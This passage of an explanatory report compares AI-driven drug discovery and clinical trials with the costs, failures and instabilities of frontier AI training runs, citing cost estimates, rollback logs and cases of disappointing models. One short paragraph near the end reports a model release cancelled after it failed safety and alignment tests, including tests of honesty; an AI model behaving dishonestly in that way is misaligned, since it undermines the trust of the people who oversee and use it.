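The results since then are mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. In a Phase IIa trial the company reported in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial was short for a disease that progresses over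 years. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, has got further, with Takeda reporting success in two Phase III trials in December 2025. Its discoverers relied heavily on computer simulation, though whether it should count as an AI drug is debatable. An approved psoriasis drug already acted on the same protein, so the trial results are better evidence that computers can help design a good molecule than that AI can find a new way to treat a disease.

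Other programmes have failed where drugs usually fail, in trials that test whether they work in patients. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment did no better than placebo in a Phase IIa trial in 2023. In 2025, Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

These results provide little evidence about the AI systems of 2026. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* puts preclinical work at four to seven years and trials at about ten and a half years on average. A drug that finishes Phase II today was discovered with methods from several years ago, and researchers will have to wait just as long to learn how well today's methods work.

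### Would better candidates make trials a formality?

Optimists such as Amodei expect much shorter trials once AI can design drugs that are very likely to work. They are partly right. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients. Researchers can also sometimes stop a trial early if the initial results are overwhelming.

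The need to test for safety limits how small or short trials can be. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, however well the drug works. If a harm takes two years to appear, the trial has to follow patients for at least that long to observe it. An AI that could reliably predict such harms would reduce the need for this testing, but regulators would first want evidence that its predictions were reliable, and that evidence would have to come from human data.

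Osteoporosis is close to a natural test of the optimists' argument. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and a drug's effect in these rats is a good predictor of its effect in patients. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, against an average of about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drug candidates remain in late-stage development, although the optimists' argument implies that companies should be keen to invest.

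Teslo blames the trials. Regulators have wanted proof that a drug prevents fractures, which are rare and unpredictable even in women at high risk. A typical trial therefore enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Competition from existing cheap generic drugs for osteoporosis may also be part of the explanation, since Scannell blames that sort of competition for declining returns elsewhere. Still, the case shows that good early tests and a high success rate are not enough to make a late stage quick or cheap.

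Cancer research gives broader evidence that slow trials discourage companies from investing. The FDA bases about 92% of its blood cancer approvals on early signs of benefit, compared with about half of its solid tumour approvals. A 2015 study that Teslo cites found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. It estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by between 7% and 23%. If that is right, slow trials also reduce the number of ideas companies are willing to test.

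AI might instead help run the trials. It can already draft regulatory documents, choose trial sites and match patients to trials, but Teslo expects only marginal gains without regulatory reform. A deliberately one-sided Owl Posting essay, which draws on conversations with five people in or near the industry, is more pessimistic. Once a drug enters trials, its developer can change the dose or the choice of patients but not the molecule. If an AI finds that one group of patients is at risk, the company may have to amend the trial plan, get new ethical approvals and retrain staff, which costs $150,000 to $300,000 and delays the trial by three to six months. Useful advice at this stage therefore tends to be to exclude patients, run another test or give up, and a company would rather have had it before the trial began.

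Investing in AI discovery can make sense even if the clinical bottleneck remains. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, written by a biotech investor, accepts that the rising cost of trials is the main cause of Eroom's law. It cites a 2024 estimate that preclinical work makes up only 7% of direct spending on a drug. But small biotech companies usually sell a drug or find a partner before Phase III, and preclinical work makes up about 30% of spending up to that point. Only a limited number of large companies can pay for late trials, and one executive recalls hearing from a large drug company, "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute." Better discovery could therefore make small biotech companies much more profitable while hardly changing the number of approved drugs.

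### What has changed the late stage itself

Human genetics has improved the odds that a drug will succeed in trials. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a protein more or less active, and their health gives researchers a clue to what a drug acting on that protein would do. This evidence comes from humans but doesn't require a trial, so it can raise predictive validity, which increases R&D productivity in Scannell and Bosley's model. Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that drug mechanisms with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as those without it, in line with The Century of Biology's range of two to three times.

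Genetic evidence makes a trial more likely to succeed, but it does not make the trial shorter. It has helped most with rare diseases that have a simple genetic cause, and less with common diseases. Scannell and colleagues also point out that rival companies can see the same genetic evidence, so many of them pursue the same targets.

The COVID-19 vaccines showed that trials can also be much faster. Developers normally finish one phase, analyse the results and then decide whether to pay for the next. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the phases in a single plan and began enrolling tens of thousands of people in July 2020 while still following the first volunteers. Manufacturers also made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine in December, less than eight months after the first volunteer received a dose.

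Overlapping the phases saved time between them, at the risk of wasting a lot of money if the vaccine failed. The pandemic also shortened the final phase, because the virus was spreading quickly. The main analysis needed only 170 cases of COVID-19 among more than 43,000 volunteers, and these took less than four months to accumulate. A company testing an osteoporosis drug could also overlap the phases, but it would still have to wait for enough volunteers to have fractures.

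Most of this speed did not last. Deloitte attributes the speed to flexible regulators, trial plans agreed in advance and unusually well-aligned investment, and finds that the industry became less willing to work this way as the emergency passed. Phase III trials took 12% longer in 2024 than in 2023.

Regulators have since made some lasting changes. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said that one large, well-run trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval, instead of the traditional two. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so requiring only one should reduce costs and the number of patients needed more than it shortens development. The same budget could still fund late-stage trials for more drugs. The FDA is also moving away from requiring animal tests for some drugs, which mainly affects the work before the first human trial.

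Teslo wants the United States to go further and copy Australia, where most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator has been notified. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast. Faster early trials would also supply more of the human data that AI needs to predict results in patients.

For diseases like osteoporosis, the largest savings would probably come from surrogate endpoints. A scan can detect a change in bone density long before enough patients have broken a bone to show whether a drug works. But researchers spent 12 years trying to persuade the FDA to accept bone density as a substitute for fractures. Teslo found that the delay had institutional rather than scientific causes. The data were scattered across companies, few companies wanted to pay for evidence that would help their competitors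 just as much, and the approval process was slow and opaque.

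## What a frontier training run involves and costs

The final training run of a leading model takes roughly two to five months, and the largest one with a detailed public estimate cost about $400 million. Final runs seem to take up only a tenth to a quarter of development compute, which is the computing a company uses to create models, including experiments and final runs but not serving users. Human trials, by comparison, take 69% of spending on a new drug. Much of this gap comes from counting the two shares differently, so it is a weaker reason to reject the comparison between final runs and human trials than it appears.

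### From first experiments to a finished model

Work on a new model starts with small training runs at several sizes. Meta's 2024 technical report on Llama 3, a family of downloadable models, describes runs that used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. Meta fitted scaling laws to the results to choose the largest model's size and how much text to train it on. The final run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3,800 times as much as the largest of these small runs.

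Some experiments use models much closer in size to the final one. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested two new features of its V3 model, also from 2024, on a version with 229 billion parameters, about a third of the final model's 671 billion. It saved money by training that version on less than 4% as much text as the final model.

OpenAI has given an unusually full account of the next step, the de-risking runs. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) summarises a conversation that Sam Altman recorded in April 2025 with Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam, who had worked on GPT-4.5. The team had started about two years earlier, when it knew a large new cluster of chips was coming. It chose the features it wanted in the model, did several large de-risking runs and drew up a long plan covering the hardware and the training method. Tootoonchian said the team almost always begins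 a final run with some problems unsolved, and has to choose between delaying the start and fixing them during the run.

The company also has to settle on a recipe before the final run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told a podcast that companies experiment so much first because "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing." Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which quotes him, gives Grok 4 as a possible example of a large model without a good enough recipe. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but it did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that companies with the biggest runs may also prefer proven recipes, because a failed gamble costs them more.

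During pretraining, engineers save checkpoints so that they can restart after a fault and test how the model is developing. They can also change the training recipe partway. During Llama 3's pretraining, Meta added more mathematics and more recent web pages, increased the model's context length in six stages, and averaged several late checkpoints to produce the final base model. A drug company can't return patients to an earlier state, and changing the treatment halfway through a trial can make the results impossible to interpret.

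Post-training used to add little to the compute used in training. DeepSeek used about 5,000 chip-hours on it for V3, or 0.2% of the total. A month later the company released R1, which it made by using reinforcement learning to train V3 to reason. This took about 147,000 more chip-hours. OpenAI shifted further towards post-training with GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, and links this to the shift.

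Evaluation and preparation for release also take time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Epoch AI thinks the main run for GPT-4.5 lasted from about May to September 2024, and OpenAI released the model in February 2025. If so, the release came about nine months after the run began, roughly twice the length of the run.

### Chips, days and dollars

Analysts usually price a run as if the company had rented every chip by the hour. The table prices three final runs this way, using $2 per chip-hour for the first two, the rate DeepSeek also assumes. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was standard for training in 2024, and the H800 is a version Nvidia made for China, with slower connections.

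| Model | Chips | Length of run | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | about 8 weeks | $5.6m |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | up to 16,000 H100s | about 11 weeks | $62m |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 40,000–100,000 H100s | 13–24 weeks | about $390m |

The training time given for Llama assumes Meta used all 16,000 chips throughout. DeepSeek's low figure attracted a lot of attention when it came out, but the company had stated plainly that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

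The GPT-4.5 figures are the least certain. Epoch AI inferred the number of chips partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, and assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the middle of each range gives about 63,000 chips running for 122 days at $2.12 an hour, or $390 million. The cost could range from $130 million with every assumption at its low end to $1.2 billion with every one at its high end, though the assumptions are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction.

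Companies have published much less about the training runs for 2026 models. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, wrote in a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre in May. In November Elon Musk still expected Grok 5 to need two or three more months to overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The training may not have been continuous, so this is only weak evidence that frontier runs have become longer.

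Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 H100s cost $480 million for 100 days, so a run of the same length on the equivalent of 500,000 H100s would cost about $2.4 billion. Such a run would be expensive even for Anthropic, but much less than the company now spends in a quarter.

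### How much of the budget goes to final runs

The best evidence on this comes from Denain and Wu, who published estimates for three companies in March 2026. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January. The dollar amounts in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

| Company | Period of spending | Development compute | Share on final runs | Cost of final runs |
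|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | $480m |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | $32m |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | $27m |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total development compute from the filings and estimated the cost of the final runs themselves. They started from the number of operations needed to train each released model, including its post-training, and converted it to dollars:

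cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. An H800 can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP at 25% utilisation takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Within the assumed ranges, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

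To combine these uncertainties, they made 50,000 random draws from the possible values. Each draw applies one utilisation rate and one price to every model, because such conditions probably affect a whole market at once. Errors therefore don't average out across models. Reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, adds more uncertainty because Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix.

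MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. Its final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and the higher figure is over a third of the company's development compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments that led to them. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its reported spending leaves out the hardware it owns.

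Companies pay for a model's training before they release it, so Denain and Wu compare each year of spending with the models released in a year that starts one quarter later. But Z.ai's spending was growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $183 million in the first half of 2025, about 85% of the total for the full twelve months. A slightly different choice of dates could also change the share considerably.

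The OpenAI estimate rests on documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the company spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put the research compute used in 2024 at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If the company spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would be 8%.

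All three figures are shares of spending, and final runs' share of operations may be higher. Chips often sit idle during research while people debug code or wait between experiments, whereas engineers keep them busy during a final run. If final runs take 10% of spending but get twice as many operations per dollar as research does, they account for 18% of operations. The same adjustment would raise MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 37%. Final runs would still account for a minority of operations at all three companies.

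The best new source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that $5.6 billion of this was spent in the second quarter, when compute was the company's largest operating expense.

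These figures separate development from serving customers, so they give only an upper limit on the cost of final runs. Development took over half the bill, or at least $4.5 billion. For final runs to make up half of that, they would have had to cost more than $2.2 billion in six months, over five times the estimate for GPT-4.5. This is possible for models as large as Anthropic's newest, but there is no direct evidence of it.

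The final training run's share of OpenAI's development compute probably fell after 2024. Epoch AI cites projections that the company's spending on development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5. According to leaked audited accounts reported by TechSpot, OpenAI's total research and development costs, including salaries, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main suppliers of compute.

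### Counting drug trials in the same way

Denain and Wu count a run as final only if it produced a released model. If a company trains a frontier-scale model and then abandons it, they count the cost as research. By contrast, the 69% share for human trials in the drug industry figures includes every trial of every drug that failed.

Counting only the trials of drugs that win approval makes the two industries look much more alike than the 69% figure suggests. In DiMasi and colleagues' figures, taking one drug through all three phases costs $339 million, or 24% of the $1,395 million total per approval. That is close to MiniMax's share, though the other two AI companies are lower, at 9.6% and 12.3%. Phase III alone costs $255 million, or 18% of the total.

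Drug costs include salaries but development compute does not, and adjusting for this widens the gap again. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the Where's Your Ed At article that first published the leaked accounts, gives the same $7.81 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2024. Final runs come to about 6% of that.

The comparison therefore depends on how the rest of the money is spent. In drug development, about 60% of that remainder pays for human trials of drugs that fail. In AI, outsiders don't know how much of the companies' research compute goes to large runs. OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion in 2024 could have paid for eleven more runs the size of GPT-4.5's, over a hundred runs a tenth as large, or many thousands of small experiments. If most of it went to medium and large runs, AI development would depend on expensive late tests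 nearly as much as drug development does.

A cheap stage can still be slow. The FDA takes about 16 months to review a new drug, although review accounts for very little of the cost. A final training run can also tie up chips that other projects need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If it had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, GPT-4.5's run occupied between a fifth and a half of them for several months, a much larger fraction than the run's share of the annual budget.

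Still, the low share makes it unlikely that the cost of final runs is the main thing holding AI companies back. The drug company in the earlier example could afford only ten large trials a year, but leading AI companies could afford several times as many final runs as they do. Epoch AI estimates that a company with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once, and OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, though it used roughly half of them to serve customers. Companies evidently think another dollar spent on experiments is worth more than another dollar spent on final runs.

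Automation could not eliminate the other 75–90% of development compute, because automated experiments still need chips. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and development in the first nine months of 2025 and $48 million on all its staff. Replacing every employee would have saved only about a third of what it spent on that compute. A shortage of compute for experiments could therefore limit automated research even if final runs did not.

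### Many changes in one run

A final run can test many changes at once because the company mostly wants to know whether the whole model is better, whereas doctors and regulators have to know whether each drug works. DeepSeek-V3 combined a new way of dividing work among the parts of its network, training to predict more than one token at a time, and 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. It also kept two major design features from DeepSeek-V2.

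Suppose a company has 20 independent improvements, each of which makes a dollar of compute go 5% further. Together they make it go about 2.7 times as far (1.05^20). If a final run that includes all 20 costs $400 million, the company pays $20 million per improvement and also gets a product. By DiMasi and colleagues' figures, testing 20 drugs in Phase III would cost $5.1 billion.

Drug researchers can share some costs by running a platform trial, which compares several drugs with the same control group and so needs fewer untreated patients. RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, worked this way. But each drug still needs its own group of treated patients, so the savings are much smaller than in a training run.

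Combining changes makes a training run more likely to fail. If each of the 20 improvements had a 1% chance of ruining the run, the run would have an 18% chance of failure. A drug that fails in Phase III does not usually harm the other drugs in a company's pipeline, but one bad change can spoil a model that contains 19 good ones. This is a large part of why labs do de-risking runs, in which they can still afford a mistake.

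The final result also gives little evidence about any single change. If two of the 20 improvements did nothing at full scale, compute would go 2.4 times as far instead of 2.7, and the company might not notice. To find out which two had failed, it would have to train the model again without them. A company can therefore release a successful model and still carry useless changes into the next one. Approval of a drug, by contrast, gives fairly direct evidence that the drug itself works.

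The two industries also differ in what a competitor can copy. A company that makes a generic drug skips the most expensive stage, because it relies on the original developer's trials and usually has to show only that its version reaches the bloodstream in the same way. An AI company that learns a rival's recipe can skip many of the experiments, but it still has to train its own model, a step that *Keeping up with the GPTs* supposes might take three months.

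If copying let companies behind the frontier skip most experiments, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which would have given it unusual help. Even so, at least on the central estimate, MiniMax spent over three times as much on other development compute as on its final runs.

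## How large training runs fail

A large training run can fail in three ways. A hardware fault can interrupt it. The training can become unstable, so that the loss jumps and the model gets worse. Or the run can finish without trouble but produce a model that isn't good enough to release or to justify its cost.

Of the ways a large training run can fail, only producing a disappointing model resembles a drug failing in a trial because it doesn't work. An interruption is more like a flood at a hospital running a trial, which wastes time and money but provides no evidence about the drug. The largest runs are interrupted every few hours, and unstable training is still a problem in 2026, but engineers can usually recover from both. Disappointing results matter more for the comparison with drugs, and outsiders know much less about them.

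### Interruptions

During training, thousands of chips work together. Each handles part of the data, and they combine their results before starting the next step, so one broken chip can stop the whole run.

Meta documented the problem unusually openly for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, and published its engineers' logbook. *OPT* (2022), the paper on the model, reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months on a cluster of 992 chips. Each time, engineers paused the run and searched for the faulty machines. They took over 100 machines out of service and estimated that the run had also restarted automatically at least 70 times, which brings the total to about one restart every 14 hours.

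Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on about sixteen times as many chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, roughly one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

Checkpoints keep the losses this low. After a fault, engineers or an automatic system can replace the broken machine and continue from the last saved copy. Suppose that saving a checkpoint takes δ minutes, the company saves one every T minutes, a restart takes R minutes, and an interruption comes every M minutes on average. Each interruption destroys about half an interval of work, so the fraction of time lost is roughly

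δ/T + (T/2 + R)/M

Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost at each interruption. The best interval between saves is √(2δM), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between interruptions. With an interruption every three hours, ten-second saves and five-minute restarts, a company should save about every eight minutes and would lose about 7% of its time. The save and restart times are invented, but the result fits Meta's figure.

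With six times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip, interruptions would come every half hour and the loss would rise to about 27%, mostly because of the restarts. In practice, the overall failure rate has grown more slowly than the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024), which presents a system for training through interruptions, cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-chip job at Meta and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. If failures had grown in proportion to the number of chips, Llama 3's training would have stopped about every half hour, though the two figures come from different clusters.

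Recovery has also become faster. *HLAT* (2024), which describes a model trained on Amazon's Trainium chips, reports that the system was up 78% of the time in an experimental run without automatic recovery and 99% of the time in the main run with it. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week, with four spare servers kept ready beside the 60 in use. *Leto* (2026) cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that another ByteDance run, on 9,600 chips, spent 97% of three months on useful training.

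Faults that don't stop the run are more dangerous. A defective chip sometimes produces wrong numbers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed it for six of Llama 3's interruptions, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. If engineers notice the fault late, the most recent checkpoints may be corrupted too, and they have to restart from an older one.

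### Unstable training

Even when the hardware works perfectly, an update to the model's parameters sometimes makes its predictions much worse, and the loss spikes. Most spikes pass within a few steps. In the worst cases the loss diverges, meaning that it stays high or keeps rising, and further training is wasted unless engineers roll the model back to an earlier checkpoint.

Meta's OPT-175B training run diverged repeatedly, and the team responded by changing settings partway through. For example, it found that a stricter limit on the size of each update helped early in training.

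Some developers of later models reported almost no trouble. DeepSeek reported that it never had to roll back V3's training, which *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, calls "remarkably stable." Moonshot, another Chinese company, reported no loss spikes in pretraining its Kimi K2 model in 2025. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows a single loss spike in the whole run of the model it is named after.

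But the problem came back when DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing component decides which parts of the network handle each piece of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes "notable instability challenges" that rollbacks could not solve, because the spikes returned. The company's engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the routing seemed to make these values worse.

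DeepSeek found two remedies. It capped the extreme values, and it made routing decisions with a slightly older copy of the parameters so that a bad update could not immediately disturb the routing as well. The second remedy slows training by about 20% while active, so the system turns it on only after a spike and a short automatic rollback, and later returns to normal training. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

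The most detailed public record comes from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, which trained six models and released their logs. Its report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), counts every time engineers or the monitoring system rolled pretraining back to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

| Model size (parameters) | Training steps | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) | Deepest as share of run |
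|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 3 | 6,005 | 1.0% |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 1 | 453 | 0.04% |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 43 | 22,124 | 2.0% |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 13 | 2,747 | 0.2% |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 5 | 2,072 | 0.2% |
| 375 billion | 450,000 | 40 | 4,217 | 0.9% |

The largest model was the least stable per step, but size wasn't the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter model needed more rollbacks than models four or five times its size. In the largest run, the team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. Every half hour, a program checked the recent loss. If the loss had stayed too high for ten steps in a row, the program restarted the run from a checkpoint saved before the loss rose.

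Automatic restarts were not always enough. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The system resumed from step 199,500, but the loss spiked again in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538. Rolling back to step 196,000 got the run past this point. About a thousand steps later it got stuck again, and the system resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 solved the problem. The team sets no limit on retries because a long series of them alerts an engineer to a bad checkpoint.

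The extra training was manageable. Even if each of the 40 rollbacks in the largest run had lost as many steps as the longest one, repeating those steps would have lengthened the run by less than 40%, and some rollbacks were much shorter. Many of the spikes also had no effect on the finished model, since 69% of those in the first phase happened in stretches of training that the team later discarded.

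A model's benchmark scores can fall sharply even when its loss is steady. The 3.7-billion-parameter model's scores on two benchmarks fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points in a later stage of training, with no spike in the loss, and recovered by the next checkpoint tested. A company that tested only the bad checkpoint could have wrongly concluded that the model was disappointing.

All of these accounts come from developers that finished and released a model. A company that abandoned an unstable run would have much less reason to write about it, so the published accounts probably make recovery look easier than it is. They do show that a run can still finish after dozens of rollbacks.

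### Models that disappointed

The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In December 2024, when the project was code-named Orion and OpenAI intended it to become GPT-5, The Wall Street Journal reported on its development in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024). According to PYMNTS's summary of the article, *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, people close to the project said that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months. New problems appeared each time, and the model fell short of the researchers' hopes. The article reportedly put the cost of each run at about half a billion dollars, not far from Epoch AI's estimate of $390 million for GPT-4.5.

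OpenAI's own statements were modest but did not describe a failure. It released GPT-4.5 as a research preview, and *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* quotes Altman's warning that the model "won't crush benchmarks." The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet* quotes OpenAI's safety document, which called GPT-4.5 the company's largest and most knowledgeable model but "not a frontier model." OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model.

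Data that OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest that GPT-4.5's pretraining itself went well. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) graphs the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) interprets the graph as showing that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, while GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was little better than GPT-4. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, so the ranking might differ for other kinds of text.

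Raschka points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that a low loss doesn't guarantee success at real tasks. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 soon outperformed GPT-4.5 despite its smaller final run because it used newer post-training methods. The closest drug equivalent is a medicine that works but loses its market to a cheaper and better one. Commercial reasons like this account for roughly a fifth of late drug failures.

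If press reports are right, Llama 4 Behemoth looks more like a drug that didn't work, because Meta gave up on it after seeing poor results. Meta announced it in April 2025 as the largest of its Llama 4 models, while it was still training. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had put off the release to June and then to the autumn or later, and that senior executives were frustrated with the team behind Llama 4. Meta did not comment, and had never publicly promised a date. Analytics India Magazine relays a later New York Times report that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of "poor internal performance," and that staff stopped testing it after the company announced a new superintelligence lab.

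DeepSeek's delayed R2, the planned successor to R1, probably belongs with the hardware failures. The Financial Times, citing three unnamed people, reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It then went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Restarts did not save the run, but the trouble was with the equipment, so the failure provides little evidence about DeepSeek's recipe.

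Much less is known about an older case, an OpenAI model called Arrakis. Fortune (2023), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had abandoned the model by mid-2023. OpenAI had hoped it would make ChatGPT cheaper to run, but it was less efficient than expected. The report does not establish how large the training run was.

In the clearest case from 2026, OpenAI decided in September to cancel the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026) also reported the cancellation. OpenAI had a model and judged it unfit to release, which differs from deliberately pausing training. Safety concerns cause about 17% of late drug failures,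 and those drugs rarely return quickly in corrected form. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months, though it isn't publicly known whether that model reuses GPT-6.1's weights (its trained parameters).

### Why nobody knows the failure rate

These cases show that finished models sometimes disappoint, even at leading companies, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Journalists hear about only some of the failures, and outsiders don't know how many large runs the companies have started.

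Drug researchers have much better records because companies must register most clinical trials in public databases. They can therefore follow hundreds of drugs through late-stage trials and count the failures, even when companies never publish the results of a failed trial. AI companies have no similar duty. Pachocki's disclosure is the closest thing to such a record for any leading AI company, but Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it covers only 13 models. OpenAI chose those models to show its progress and did not claim to include abandoned runs.

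In a rough calculation, the failure rate depends heavily on how many failed runs went unreported. If all 13 models count as successes and OpenAI's only failures were Arrakis and one early Orion run, the rate is 2 in 15, or 13%. If OpenAI also abandoned six runs that nobody reported, the rate rises to 8 in 21, or 38%, not far below the 45% of projects that fail Phase III in Chancellor's recent figures. OpenAI's research budget for 2024 alone could have covered six such runs.

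Even with a full list of runs, we would still have to decide which ones failed. A company running a Phase III trial has to state in advance what result would count as success, whereas an AI company can decide afterwards, and its standard depends on what rivals have released in the meantime. Behemoth, for example, might have looked impressive a year earlier. The choice of test matters too. GPT-4.5 was a success if judged by pretraining loss or by whether OpenAI released it, but a failure if judged by whether customers found it worth the price.

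The failure rate of final runs would also depend on how early companies catch their mistakes. If a recipe does badly in a de-risking run, the company can drop it before the final run, much as a drug company drops a weak candidate after Phase II. A low failure rate could therefore mean that large runs are easy to get right, or that companies spend a lot on medium-sized runs to catch bad recipes first.

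### What survives a failure

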